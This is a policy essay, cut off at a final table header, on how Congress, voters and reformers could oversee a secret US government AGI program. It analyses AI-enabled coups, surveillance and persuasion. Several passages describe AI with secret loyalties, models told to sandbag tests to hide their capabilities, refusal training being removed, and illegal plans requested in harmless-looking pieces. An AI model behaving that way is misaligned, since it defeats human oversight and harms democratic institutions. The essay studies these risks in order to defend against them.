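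In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh describes three choices for whoever leads the race during an intelligence explosion: press on and hand control to a superhuman AI, sabotage competitors to gain time, or make a deal with them. He thinks that handing over control would probably let AI take over and that sabotage could plausibly lead to a third world war. He favors a deal, which is also the easiest choice for a later government to reverse, since it could withdraw. If he is right about the dangers, voters could not correct either of the other two choices, which are also easier for an official to make in secret.

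Advocates can fairly answer that waiting may be irreversible too. If China built superintelligence first because American officials had put off a decision until after an election, voters could not undo that either. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who must decide whether to delay a training run by three months. Their safety measurements are ambiguous, and they have intelligence reports that China has stolen their system and is racing ahead. They would have to decide within days, regardless of when the next election was.

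Presidents have always made some irreversible decisions, including using the atomic bomb, and the Constitution does not require them to wait for voters. But voters kept their power over President Truman after he used the bomb, and his party lost both chambers of Congress in 1946. With AGI, a president might make many irreversible decisions in a single year, and one of them could determine whether later voters had any power.

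### Could Congress act sooner?

Congress meets during most of the year, so it can respond without waiting for an election. Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness recalls how quickly Congress moved when the coronavirus reached the United States. Senate Republicans introduced their first version of the main relief bill on 19 March 2020. The Senate passed the final version, which provided about $2 trillion, by 96 to 0 on 25 March, and President Trump signed it two days later. Aschenbrenner expects AI to shock the government into a similar response, late and crude but enormous in scale.

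Members of Congress acted quickly in March 2020 because they could see what was happening. Case numbers rose every day, hospitals warned that they would run out of beds, and the stock market fell. Members could follow all of this without a security clearance. If the emergency were a president's misuse of a classified system, most of them would have nothing to react to. Marsh adds that the leaders of a country in a race can more easily claim a strategic need to keep access to the best models to themselves.

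The president also wanted the relief bill, so Congress did not need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The Angola ban better shows how fast Congress can act when a president objects. President Ford signed it on 9 February 1976, 58 days after the New York Times revealed the scale of the CIA's operation there. At the pace Aschenbrenner describes, AI would make about 19 months of progress in that time.

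Marsh wrote that Congress as a whole "moves very slowly" and that only a few members have the background to deal with AGI. He still wants it involved, because its members hold many different views and its priorities change less abruptly than those of a new administration. A Congress that already understood AGI could act faster once it learned the facts.

### After the vote, before the winners take office

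The old government stays in power for a time after an election. After the election of 7 November 2028, the old Congress will keep its powers for 57 days, until 3 January, and the departing president will stay in office for 74 days, until 20 January. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, those 74 days would bring about five months' worth of progress at the old pace. At Aschenbrenner's pace, they would bring about two years' worth. The handover is much faster in Britain, where Harold Wilson replaced Edward Heath four days after the election of February 1974.

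Outgoing American presidents keep all their legal powers until their successors take office. President George H. W. Bush lost the election of November 1992, and the next month he sent about 25,000 troops to Somalia and pardoned six officials over Iran-Contra. His successor, Bill Clinton, supported the Somalia mission but had to manage it when it went wrong, and he could not revoke the pardons.

A departing president no longer faces an election, but he knows a successor will soon be able to read the program's records. That could restrain him if he expects an investigation. It could also encourage him, especially if his party has just lost, to quickly destroy the records, pardon the officials involved, or finish something the next president would stop.

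The winner may know little about the program during these weeks. By custom, presidents let their elected successors receive secret intelligence briefings, but they decide when the briefings start. Joe Biden received his first daily intelligence briefing as president-elect on 30 November 2020, 27 days after the election. A president could also leave the AGI program out of the briefings, and a successor who didn't know about it couldn't object.

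## Could the program itself weaken elections and Congress?

A president who hides a program from voters and legislators might also use it against them, to outmaneuver Congress, find reporters' sources or win votes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the extreme case, in which a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy.

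One route is an executive coup, in which a head of state uses the office he already holds to remove the limits on his power one by one. In a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example, though it did not involve AI. The country was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

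Forethought considers AI that surpasses top human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, a level far beyond the systems of April 2025. Such AI would create three risk factors. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that helps them gain power, while courts, legislators and rivals have nothing as good.

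Davidson told AXRP that singular loyalty might be enough for an executive coup if robots replaced soldiers and obeyed the president regardless of the law. The president might not need secret loyalties, because he could argue openly that military systems should obey their commander-in-chief. Davidson found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough. He thought its most obvious use would be advising a president on how to bring loyal systems into the government and armed forces.

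A president can weaken elections and Congress without completing a coup. Winning over one more senator or silencing one witness might be enough, and a president with exclusive access to the AGI could try either long before anyone built robot soldiers.

A government AGI project would make exclusive access more likely by merging the companies that now compete. Forethought expects that a head of state could demand unrestricted use of the project's best systems on national security grounds. Fewer researchers would need access as AI took over their work. Fisher (2025) adds in *Liberty by Design* that some AI laboratories already limit which technical staff can use their newest systems. An employee who lost access might therefore suspect nothing, and one person could become the only user without anyone else knowing.

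### What exclusive access could do

Forethought describes a fictional head of state who puts all advanced AI development under one agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages. He spies on the public, takes selected opponents to court, and stages a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power to justify emergency rule. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. Some of these steps are much more plausible than others.

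Political strategy is the most ordinary of them. A president needs few votes to block Congress. Just over a third of either chamber can sustain a veto, and winning over one or two members of a committee may stop a subpoena. An AI system could work out what each member wants, such as a new bridge or help against a primary opponent, and whom to approach first. Presidents have always bargained like this, but their staff can study only some members closely. With enough AI labor, a president could have all 535 studied closely every day.

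Davidson told AXRP that he expected AI to become good at strategy later than at coding or mathematics. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs, but a political plan may take months to succeed or fail, and its result has many causes. A system that could outwit Congress might therefore arrive some time after one that could automate much of AI research.

A capable system could also search the law for ways around Congress. It might find the legal classification of a cyber operation that would require officials to inform the fewest legislators, or an account from which they could lawfully pay for work that Congress had refused to fund. Forethought points out that governments have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labor, officials could examine every tax return and permit of the president's opponents and leave his allies alone. Fisher argues that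 laws are so numerous and complex that almost everyone breaks one at some point.

Courts could reject a bad legal argument or throw out a selective prosecution. But court fights can last for years, as the one over Donald McGahn's testimony did, and a president might only need to delay an inquiry until after an election.

Surveillance would help him more directly. Fisher explains that governments have been able to record communications for decades but lacked enough people to analyze them. Suppose officials wanted to read the messages of every member of Congress, their staff and a thousand reporters, about 15,000 people in all. If each person sent 100 messages a day and an analyst could read 1,000, the work would take 1,500 analysts, any of whom might object, but an AI system could do it without them.

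A president could use AI to search private conversations and learn how a senator planned to vote, or find out before a story appeared which official had spoken to the reporter. The White House ordered wiretaps after the first report of the Cambodia bombing in 1969, but AI could search far more conversations than those wiretaps covered. Spying without warrants would almost certainly be illegal, so exposure would be risky for the president, but the spying would also help identify people who might expose it.

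Forethought also raises a slower danger, that a government funded mostly by AI projects might have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered. Similarly, governments that live on oil revenue are often less accountable than those that tax their citizens. In the United States, Congress would still have to approve how officials spent the money, so voters would probably lose more leverage than legislators would.

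### How well does AI persuade people?

The evidence about persuasion is much better than the evidence about strategy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The researchers assigned partners at random and did not tell participants whether theirs was an AI or a person. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

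The human persuaders included professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect compared with a neutral, non-political chat, and how much more effective AI was.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
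| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practiced against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. They tied with AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Those limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

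In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

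We can't tell from these results how many votes AI could change. The researchers did not measure how anyone voted, though they cite other research in which AI shifted voters' preferences. Their participants were paid and had agreed to talk, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger. AI's effect on opinions may also differ from its effect on behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to take actions such as signing real petitions. AI's effects on what people thought did not reliably match its effects on what they did.

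A persuasive system's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. About 60,000 Ohio voters could have reversed the 2004 presidential election by switching sides. If 2% of conversations changed a vote, which is only a guess, a campaign would have needed to talk to 3 million Ohioans, more than half of those who voted there. A persuasive system could still decide a very close race, especially if it talked to people just before they voted, but the evidence gives little support to Forethought's scenario of landslides.

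The experiments also provide little evidence about exclusive access, because they used commercial models that rival campaigns could use too. If AI persuades mainly by supplying more information faster, a more capable secret model might not be much more persuasive. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the people who control AI systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. Officials who controlled the models that everyone else used could use this power to tilt an election without contacting voters directly.

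### Fewer people who could talk

Past secrets reached voters and Congress through people inside the programs, such as Hal Knight, who testified about Cambodia, and Edward Snowden. James Comey helped change Bush's surveillance program by refusing to approve it. AI systems doing these men's jobs might have kept quiet and obeyed.

Fisher lists many informal restraints that automation could remove. Employees can quit, refuse an order or tell an outsider, and a conspiracy becomes harder to maintain as it grows. He adds that an oversight committee depends on workers who will go around their superiors to report misconduct. If AI systems answered only to a president, the intelligence committees might never learn that he had ignored their rules.

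A simple example shows how much the number of insiders could matter. Suppose that each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of disclosing an abuse in any year. With n insiders, the chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Insiders | Within 1 year | Within 21 months | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 83% | 98% |
| 300 | 26% | 41% | 70% |
| 50 | 5% | 8% | 18% |
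| 5 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |

The middle column covers the time from an inauguration to the midterm elections. A program with 300 insiders would be about the size of the core team that Aschenbrenner expects. The president in the earlier example refrained from spying on a rival if voters had more than a 25% chance of finding out. The chance of disclosure would reach 25% in less than four months with 1,000 insiders, but it would take almost six years with 50, longer than a presidential term.

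Nobody knows the true yearly chance that an insider will talk, and insiders do not decide independently, because they work under the same secrecy rules and may all believe in the mission. Suppose that half of all programs have a loyal culture in which nobody ever talks, while each insider in the other half has a 0.2% chance of talking each year. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a disclosure within a year falls from 63% to about 43% for a program with 1,000 insiders. For a program with 50, it stays at about 5%. The simple formula therefore overstates how much a large staff raises the chance of disclosure.

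Insiders can also act together, as Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, did in 2004. If a president's conduct were so shocking that each of 50 insiders had a 2% chance per year of revealing it, the yearly chance that at least one would do so would rise to about 64%. But he could choose the 50 most loyal people and use AI to watch them. If that cut each person's chance to 0.02%, the combined chance would be about 1%.

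An AI system might report an abuse itself, but *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) explains that the producer can monitor and modify the system's internal operation, which a company cannot do to a human employee. If a president's allies ran the program, they could look for a tendency to report misconduct and train it away.

Most of this loss had not yet happened in late 2026, because people still did much of the important research at the leading AI companies. Even a highly automated program would need people to guard its buildings and repair its machines. These workers could reveal that the program existed, but they might not know what the president asked it to do.

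### Would other people's AI keep the president in check?

Legislators, political parties and news organizations would also have AI. Fisher thinks the legislature and courts could use AI to oversee much more of what the government does. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities.

Suppose instead that the secret program is a year ahead of any public system. Public AI could still compare budget figures, notice contradictions in an official's testimony and answer a misleading campaign message within minutes. It might also find a flaw in a legal argument that a better system had produced, because the argument has to persuade human judges. A reporter's AI could do much less if the evidence were in a classified log she could not obtain.

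The program's lead would matter more in hacking. A stronger system could find security flaws that a senator's own system had missed, and someone could use them to read her files without her knowing. She might also not know that her system was inferior. Forethought warns that a small group could hide how capable its AI was, for example by telling it to do badly on tests.

Good AI advice would not give legislators new powers, either. Davidson told AXRP that outsiders' AI could analyze and recommend but would lack legal authority to take official actions. The Democrats who wanted to see the testing framework in 2026 would still have needed a majority to issue subpoenas, even with better AI.

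The executive branch could also limit the publicly available AI systems that were supposed to keep it in check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how companies or countries with a temporary lead might shape regulation to make their power last. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly officials can cut off public access to a model. Nobody has shown that those officials meant to weaken a political opponent, but a president could use the same power to keep the secret program ahead. Because advanced AI poses real security risks, the president's motives would be hard to judge.

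### Could the systems refuse?

Developers could train the program's AI to refuse unlawful orders. If the training worked, the AI would refuse a president who asked for senators' private messages, as Comey refused Bush. The training would restrain him less if he used the AI to bargain with senators or search for loopholes, because both can be legal. Forethought adds that some misuse may become apparent only over many sessions, so a president could ask for an illegal plan in harmless-looking pieces.

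He might also get a version without the restrictions. Researchers often retrain models for legitimate reasons, and retraining can remove a model's tendency to refuse. If the program were far ahead, outside inspectors might be unable to tell whether its systems would disobey him. The program's own AI could help inspect them, but it might have the same secret loyalty.

Refusal still has some use despite these weaknesses. Forethought argues that many leaders would abuse such power only if they had an easy opportunity. A president who had to order engineers to remove a safeguard would have to involve more people, and one of them might reveal the order.

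Building a secretly loyal system would also be risky for the leader. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that anyone who built one should worry that it had hidden aims of its own. Davidson doubted that this would stop a company that already trusted its safety tests, but agreed that serious concern about hidden aims would make companies more cautious. A president who thought he was in a race with China might accept that risk.

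### Elections run by the states

State officials administer American elections under state and federal law, thousands of local offices count the votes, and most voters use paper ballots that people can recount by hand. Forethought worries about a head of state who replaces electoral officials with loyal AI. An American president could not do that simply by automating the federal government, because state and local election officials do not work for the president.

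A secret program that was far ahead in hacking could attack the computers that store voter lists and report results, though it could not change marks on paper ballots. Forethought warns that military systems that share software might also share flaws, and the same could be true of election offices that use the same suppliers. Officials might not discover that thousands of names were missing until people arrived to vote. Backup lists and provisional ballots would help, but the losing side could still use the confusion to dispute the result. An attacker would need to disrupt only a few states, because a close presidential election depends on them.

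State control also protects only the conduct of the election. Suppose a president used the program to identify a reporter's source and stop the story, and then to find a minor offense for which to prosecute his strongest rival. Even if the states counted every ballot correctly, voters would have chosen without the facts or the candidate they needed to hold him to account.

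## Which reforms could make these checks work under secrecy?

Reformers have proposed several ways to inform legislators and voters in time, or to stop an abuse without waiting for either. Each proposal addresses at least one of three failures: overseers do not know what officials are doing, they know but are not free to act, or they act too late. Most proposals fix one failure but not another, so a determined president can still evade them.

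### Can secrets be checked after the fact?

In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), Michael Colaresi argues that democracies can keep secrets and still hold officials to account, as long as the secrets reliably come out later. That requires a legislature able to investigate, information laws that eventually reach national security files, and legal protection for reporters. Officials who expect the files to be opened in ten years have a reason to behave now. Colaresi also argues that voters who count on later disclosure have more reason to support their government in a crisis. He compared democracies and found that those with stronger oversight of this kind had more success in international disputes, although this does not prove that oversight was the cause.

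In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar doubts that judges and legislators can effectively oversee executive secrecy, because they learn secrets mainly from the executive and can't tell what it has left out. Giving more legislators access creates a similar problem, because voters can't see how well those legislators behave in secret. Sagar concludes that unauthorized disclosure is often the most effective check, but he is uneasy about it because leakers have motives of their own. He would excuse a whistleblower for breaking the law only under strict conditions. For example, she should have clear evidence of serious wrongdoing, reveal no more than necessary and give her name so that others can judge her motives.

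The American record supports parts of both arguments. The Church Committee used old files to uncover decades of abuses, as Colaresi would hope. But the military destroyed the true records of the Cambodia strikes, and the CIA destroyed its interrogation recordings. Wyden only knew that Clapper's answer was false because the executive had told his committee the truth in secret.

An AGI program would weaken both scholars' remedies. A leader who had used the program to make himself impossible to remove would not fear disclosure ten years later. Leaks require insiders, and AI could replace most of them. The most useful reforms would therefore give overseers evidence early, without relying on the executive to hand it over.

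### Reports that keep pace with the technology

Officials now notify Congress of many secret programs when they begin, then at fixed intervals or when something significant changes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a schedule better suited to AI. Technical teams would report every quarter, each time they increased "effective compute" by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra computing power. AI companies have used twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases as thresholds in their own safety policies.

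Reports would come more often as progress sped up. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, requiring a report at each doubling would produce about three reports. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers an intelligence explosion in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that rate, a report would be due about every 22 days. A president who restricted a covert action finding to the Gang of Eight for 180 days could let about eight doublings pass before having to justify the restriction again.

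Hastings-Woodhouse would send the reports to the project's board, some executive officials and two internal teams, but not to Congress. Legislators could add the intelligence committees to the list. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The NSA would run the new version. In 1979, any official could write a CRITIC warning, but only the NSA could send it on. Congress would need another way to receive warnings if the NSA itself were misusing the program.

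Senators could learn from a report on capabilities that a system could break into their email, but not whether anyone had used it to do so. To tell them that, officials would have to report particular uses of the system, such as any against a legislator, reporter or candidate. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests, and such a rule could help define which uses officials must report.

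Officials could evade the first kind of report by telling a system to do badly on tests, and the second by describing the surveillance of a reporter as counterintelligence. Automatic logs copied to Congress would be harder to evade than reports that rely on an official's own description, though someone in Congress would still need the time and skill to read them.

### Giving Congress its own experts

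Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and sharing advanced capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has exclusive access. Congress had its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. A new one would need engineers with security clearances and permission to use the program's systems. If managers claimed that a system could not plan a cyberattack, a committee's engineer could test the claim by asking the system to plan one.

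These engineers could use the model through a terminal in a secure room, which would add less risk of theft than giving them a copy. But the executive might give them a weaker version or watch what they asked. The CIA supplied the computers for the Senate's torture inquiry, and CIA employees then searched the committee's files. Congress should therefore insist on computers that the agency it is overseeing does not administer.

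Engineers could confirm that they had the right model by checking its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. They would need to trust the hardware that calculated the code, and the fingerprint wouldn't show whether officials had a better model they had never mentioned.

A dedicated committee could put this expertise to use. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended either a joint intelligence committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber with authority over both policy and money. Congress adopted neither proposal. An AGI committee with authority over both policy and money would not have to persuade a separate appropriations committee to act on what it knew.

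The law creating the committee should entitle every member and a few technical staff to the same information, because a president could otherwise try to brief only the chair and the senior minority member. Even a fully informed committee would be unlikely to restrain the president if it became as attached to the AGI program as the atomic energy committee did to the program it oversaw. Limiting how long members serve on the committee would reduce that risk, but it would also leave the committee with less expertise.

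### A safe way to tell Congress

Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If it is not, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and get instructions on doing so securely.

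An intelligence officer used this law in August 2019 to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. But the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity as the law defines it. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, and after public pressure the administration handed it over, about six weeks after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

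The same legal argument could keep a complaint about AGI from Congress, because a president who asks a Pentagon system how to defeat a political opponent is not obviously conducting an intelligence activity either. Congress could close this gap by letting employees and contractors report any use of the program directly to a committee, whoever ordered it.

Hastings-Woodhouse focuses on complaints inside the project. She would copy a process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which an employee's technical objection goes to three reviewers, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate can present the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee can appeal. She warns that nobody has tested whether existing whistleblower law protects people who use such channels. Contractors have protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health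 or safety, but such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree about the risks of AI. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

That wording fits reports of dangerous experiments better than reports of political abuse. An engineer who learned that the White House was using the program to plan a campaign might not consider it a catastrophe or an obvious crime, so the law would also have to protect reports of partisan use.

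Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand records and report to Congress, so they could help even if no employee came forward. But a president can dismiss them. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

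### A board that can refuse

The most powerful body in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give it legal authority to decide whether teams could train large models beyond each new computing threshold or use finished models for specified research. The teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was acceptably safe. They would present one before training, after the first main phase of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and whenever they wanted to give the model access to more data, systems or computing power. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

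Unlike a congressional committee, the board could stop a dangerous step before it was taken, without passing a law over the president's veto. Its members would have as much access to the data centers, staff and information as on-site contractors. That partly answers Sagar's objection, because they could look for themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any technical staff member halt a training run immediately through a designated colleague. More senior officials would then decide whether to extend the pause.

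Hastings-Woodhouse models the proposed board mainly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board but would give it more power. The Safety Board can inspect nuclear weapons sites, and the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding decisions, but mostly about companies' reactors, which matter less to a president than a weapons program.

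The new board would judge technical safety, leaving decisions about strategic use to other officials. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the line between the two is blurred, and she puts the concentration of power outside the scope of her report. If officials wanted to connect a model to the NSA's store of intercepted messages, the board would have to approve the wider access. But it would mainly ask whether the model would behave as intended, so it could approve a reliable tool for spying on senators. Congress could let the board consider abuse as well, but that would give unelected experts more control over policy. Maskin and Tirole's model gives a reason for caution, because voters cannot remove such experts.

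A president could also weaken the board by choosing or dismissing its members. The president would nominate them, because the Constitution does not let Congress itself appoint officials with this kind of executive power. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has grown more doubtful about laws that protect agency heads from dismissal. A president might instead leave seats empty, so Congress should bar training runs while the board lacks a quorum. A president could still split a large run into pieces below the threshold, unless the board could count related runs together.

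### Permission that runs out

Congress could also authorize the program for a limited time. Supporters would need a majority in both chambers to continue it, whereas opponents of a permanent program may need two-thirds to stop it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended multiyear contracting authority, which is closer to the opposite approach.

The history of Section 215 of the Patriot Act shows how much the effect of an expiry date depends on what members know. The government used the section to collect telephone records in bulk, and Congress renewed it for four years in 2011, while the collection was still secret. The administration had prepared a classified explanation for all members, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. By the time the section next expired, in June 2015, Snowden had publicly exposed the program. Congress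 let the authority lapse for a day, then passed a law ending the bulk collection.

An expiry date on funding would do little if a company had already paid for the system, so Congress would have to put one on the legal authority to run it. That authority would need frequent renewal during an intelligence explosion. At the pace Aschenbrenner expects, about ten years' worth of progress would happen between yearly votes, and about two and a half years' worth between quarterly votes. Congress struggles to finish its ordinary spending bills once a year, so members might approve quarterly renewals without much thought. A president could encourage this by attaching the renewal to a bill that nobody wanted to defeat. He could also claim that, as commander-in-chief, he didn't need permission.

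### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a check into the AI systems themselves. AI agents in sensitive government jobs would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to carry out legal orders by illegal means. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its user into trouble.

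Human officials have more to fear from breaking the law than AI agents do, because they can be imprisoned or sued. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes an inmate by tricking staff into withholding his medicine. The inmate could sue a human warden but not an AI, which is not a legal person, and the state may be immune from lawsuits. At the workshop described in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), few participants disputed that liability would deter the government's AI agents less than its human employees.

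O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government to test agents before using them in such jobs, and to reject any that fall below a minimum score. Chip designers might help by making hardware that runs only certified agents, and Congress could require the government to use it. An agent could refuse an order as soon as it received it, even if no legislator knew about the program. So this is the only proposal here that could stop an abuse even if no human overseer found out in time.

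The system would still need to know what the law requires. If it relied on its own judgment, it might reach very unusual conclusions. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider having it predict what a court would decide, assuming that it does not bribe the judge, hide evidence or persuade the president to pardon it. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind the executive branch, especially when officials apply them in secret.

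The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. After September 11, the department's lawyers wrote opinions concluding that the NSA's warrantless surveillance was lawful. An AI system that had to accept those opinions would have kept working on the program in 2004, when Comey refused to certify it. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government systems to disobey a president's interpretation. They also worry about giving one judge the power to redirect every government AI system at once, and suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first.

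A system that understood the law perfectly would still help a president do many harmful things that are legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that existing laws may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when people do them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. Bargaining with a senator may be one example. Strict obedience to the law can cause trouble too. O'Keefe and colleagues report concerns that automatic compliance could give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to enforce so aggressively.

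A president might avoid all of this by ordering engineers to retrain a copy of the system. Certified chips would make that harder, but only if he could not obtain other chips or control the body that issued the certificates.

### Would allies be a better check?

An international AGI project would give a say to foreign leaders, whom a president can't dismiss. In a proposal for Forethought, William MacAskill suggests nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to set on its behavior, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

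Under that rule, any four of the eight partners could block a major decision, but the United States could make an ordinary one alone. The accompanying draft treaty omits the founders' separate vote and lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought all of the 23% available to them and other investors, the United States would hold about 68% of the voting shares. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself unless the treaty fixed its vote at 52%.

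MacAskill thinks a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian, because each partner would fear losing power to the others and the median leader would be less likely than a randomly chosen one to want authoritarian rule. If each leader independently has a 10% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five of nine do is about 0.09%. But that calculation assumes equal votes. If one country has 52% of the vote, its leader decides ordinary matters, and the risk on those is 10% again.

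The partners would have other ways to resist. Half the project's computing would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country could use kill switches on the data centers, and each country would hold one part of the encrypted model weights. Some could also withhold equipment needed to make chips. MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might reject the kill switches, and suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Dividing the weights would not stop an American president from misusing a model once the project had combined the parts to run it.

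Allies would have a strong reason to stop a president from using the project against them, but less reason to protect his domestic opponents. They might not know about domestic misuse, or might keep quiet to preserve their own access. Britain's GCHQ worked closely with the NSA on surveillance that the public learned about only from Edward Snowden's leaks.

In the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In July 1945, Britain consented to its use against Japan. When leading senators learned of the agreement in 1947, they objected to a foreign veto over American weapons, and Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. Congress might object to an allied veto over AGI for the same reason.

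Partner governments would therefore probably check a president's foreign ambitions more reliably than Congress would, especially if his party controlled both chambers. Congress would have more reason and more legal authority than those governments to protect American elections. MacAskill only tentatively prefers an international project. He worries that it would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

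### Bills before Congress

The main bills of 2025 and 2026 contained parts of these proposals, but applied them mostly to companies. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced a bill that would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems and propose ways to manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Marsha Blackburn (Republican) co-sponsored it. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that when Trump made a different set of reviews voluntary in June 2026, Hawley said Congress should make that sort of monitoring mandatory. Hawley's bill would give the executive much more information about companies' systems, but would not give Congress an independent view of the executive's own.

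The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report dangers or violations at AI companies, including those who report to Congress. The House intelligence and defense bills deal with the government's own conduct, but neither would give overseers the power to refuse a training run.

All these bills will lapse if they don't become law before the current Congress ends. Hawley's support suggests that some Republicans might vote for mandatory reviews of companies, but it is weaker evidence that they would limit what a Republican president could do with a government system.

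### The price of letting more people in

Every additional person with access could become a spy or a target for one. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of giving secrets to a foreign power. In a project with 300 insiders, adding 50 legislators and staff would raise the yearly chance of at least one betrayal from about 26% to 30%. In a project with only five insiders, adding the same 50 would raise it from 0.5% to 5.4%. The extra risk would look much worse in the smaller project, where outside oversight would be most needed.

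Legislators could read logs of how officials used an AGI system without seeing its weights or training methods. Keeping Congress out would also not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union secrets from inside the Manhattan Project while most of Congress knew nothing about the project.

Delay could be harmful if China were close behind. If the board took a week to consider each of four safety cases, it would use up almost a third of a three-month lead. Reviewers could save time by working alongside the technical teams and starting before training finished. Congress could also allow an emergency exception. The exception should expire within days and require the president to tell the committee immediately, because otherwise he could use it to avoid review altogether.

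Partisan leaks are the hardest risk to reduce. A member of Congress could reveal one misleading fact from a secret briefing shortly before an election, and officials might be unable to correct it without revealing more. Fear of such leaks would give a president an excuse to tell Congress less. Giving both parties the same documents and access to independent engineers would make a false account easier to challenge. But members could still leak selectively, as the executive branch has often done.

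The table shows which failures each proposal could address and how an executive might evade it.

| Proposal | Not knowing | Not free to act | Acting too late | Likely evasion |
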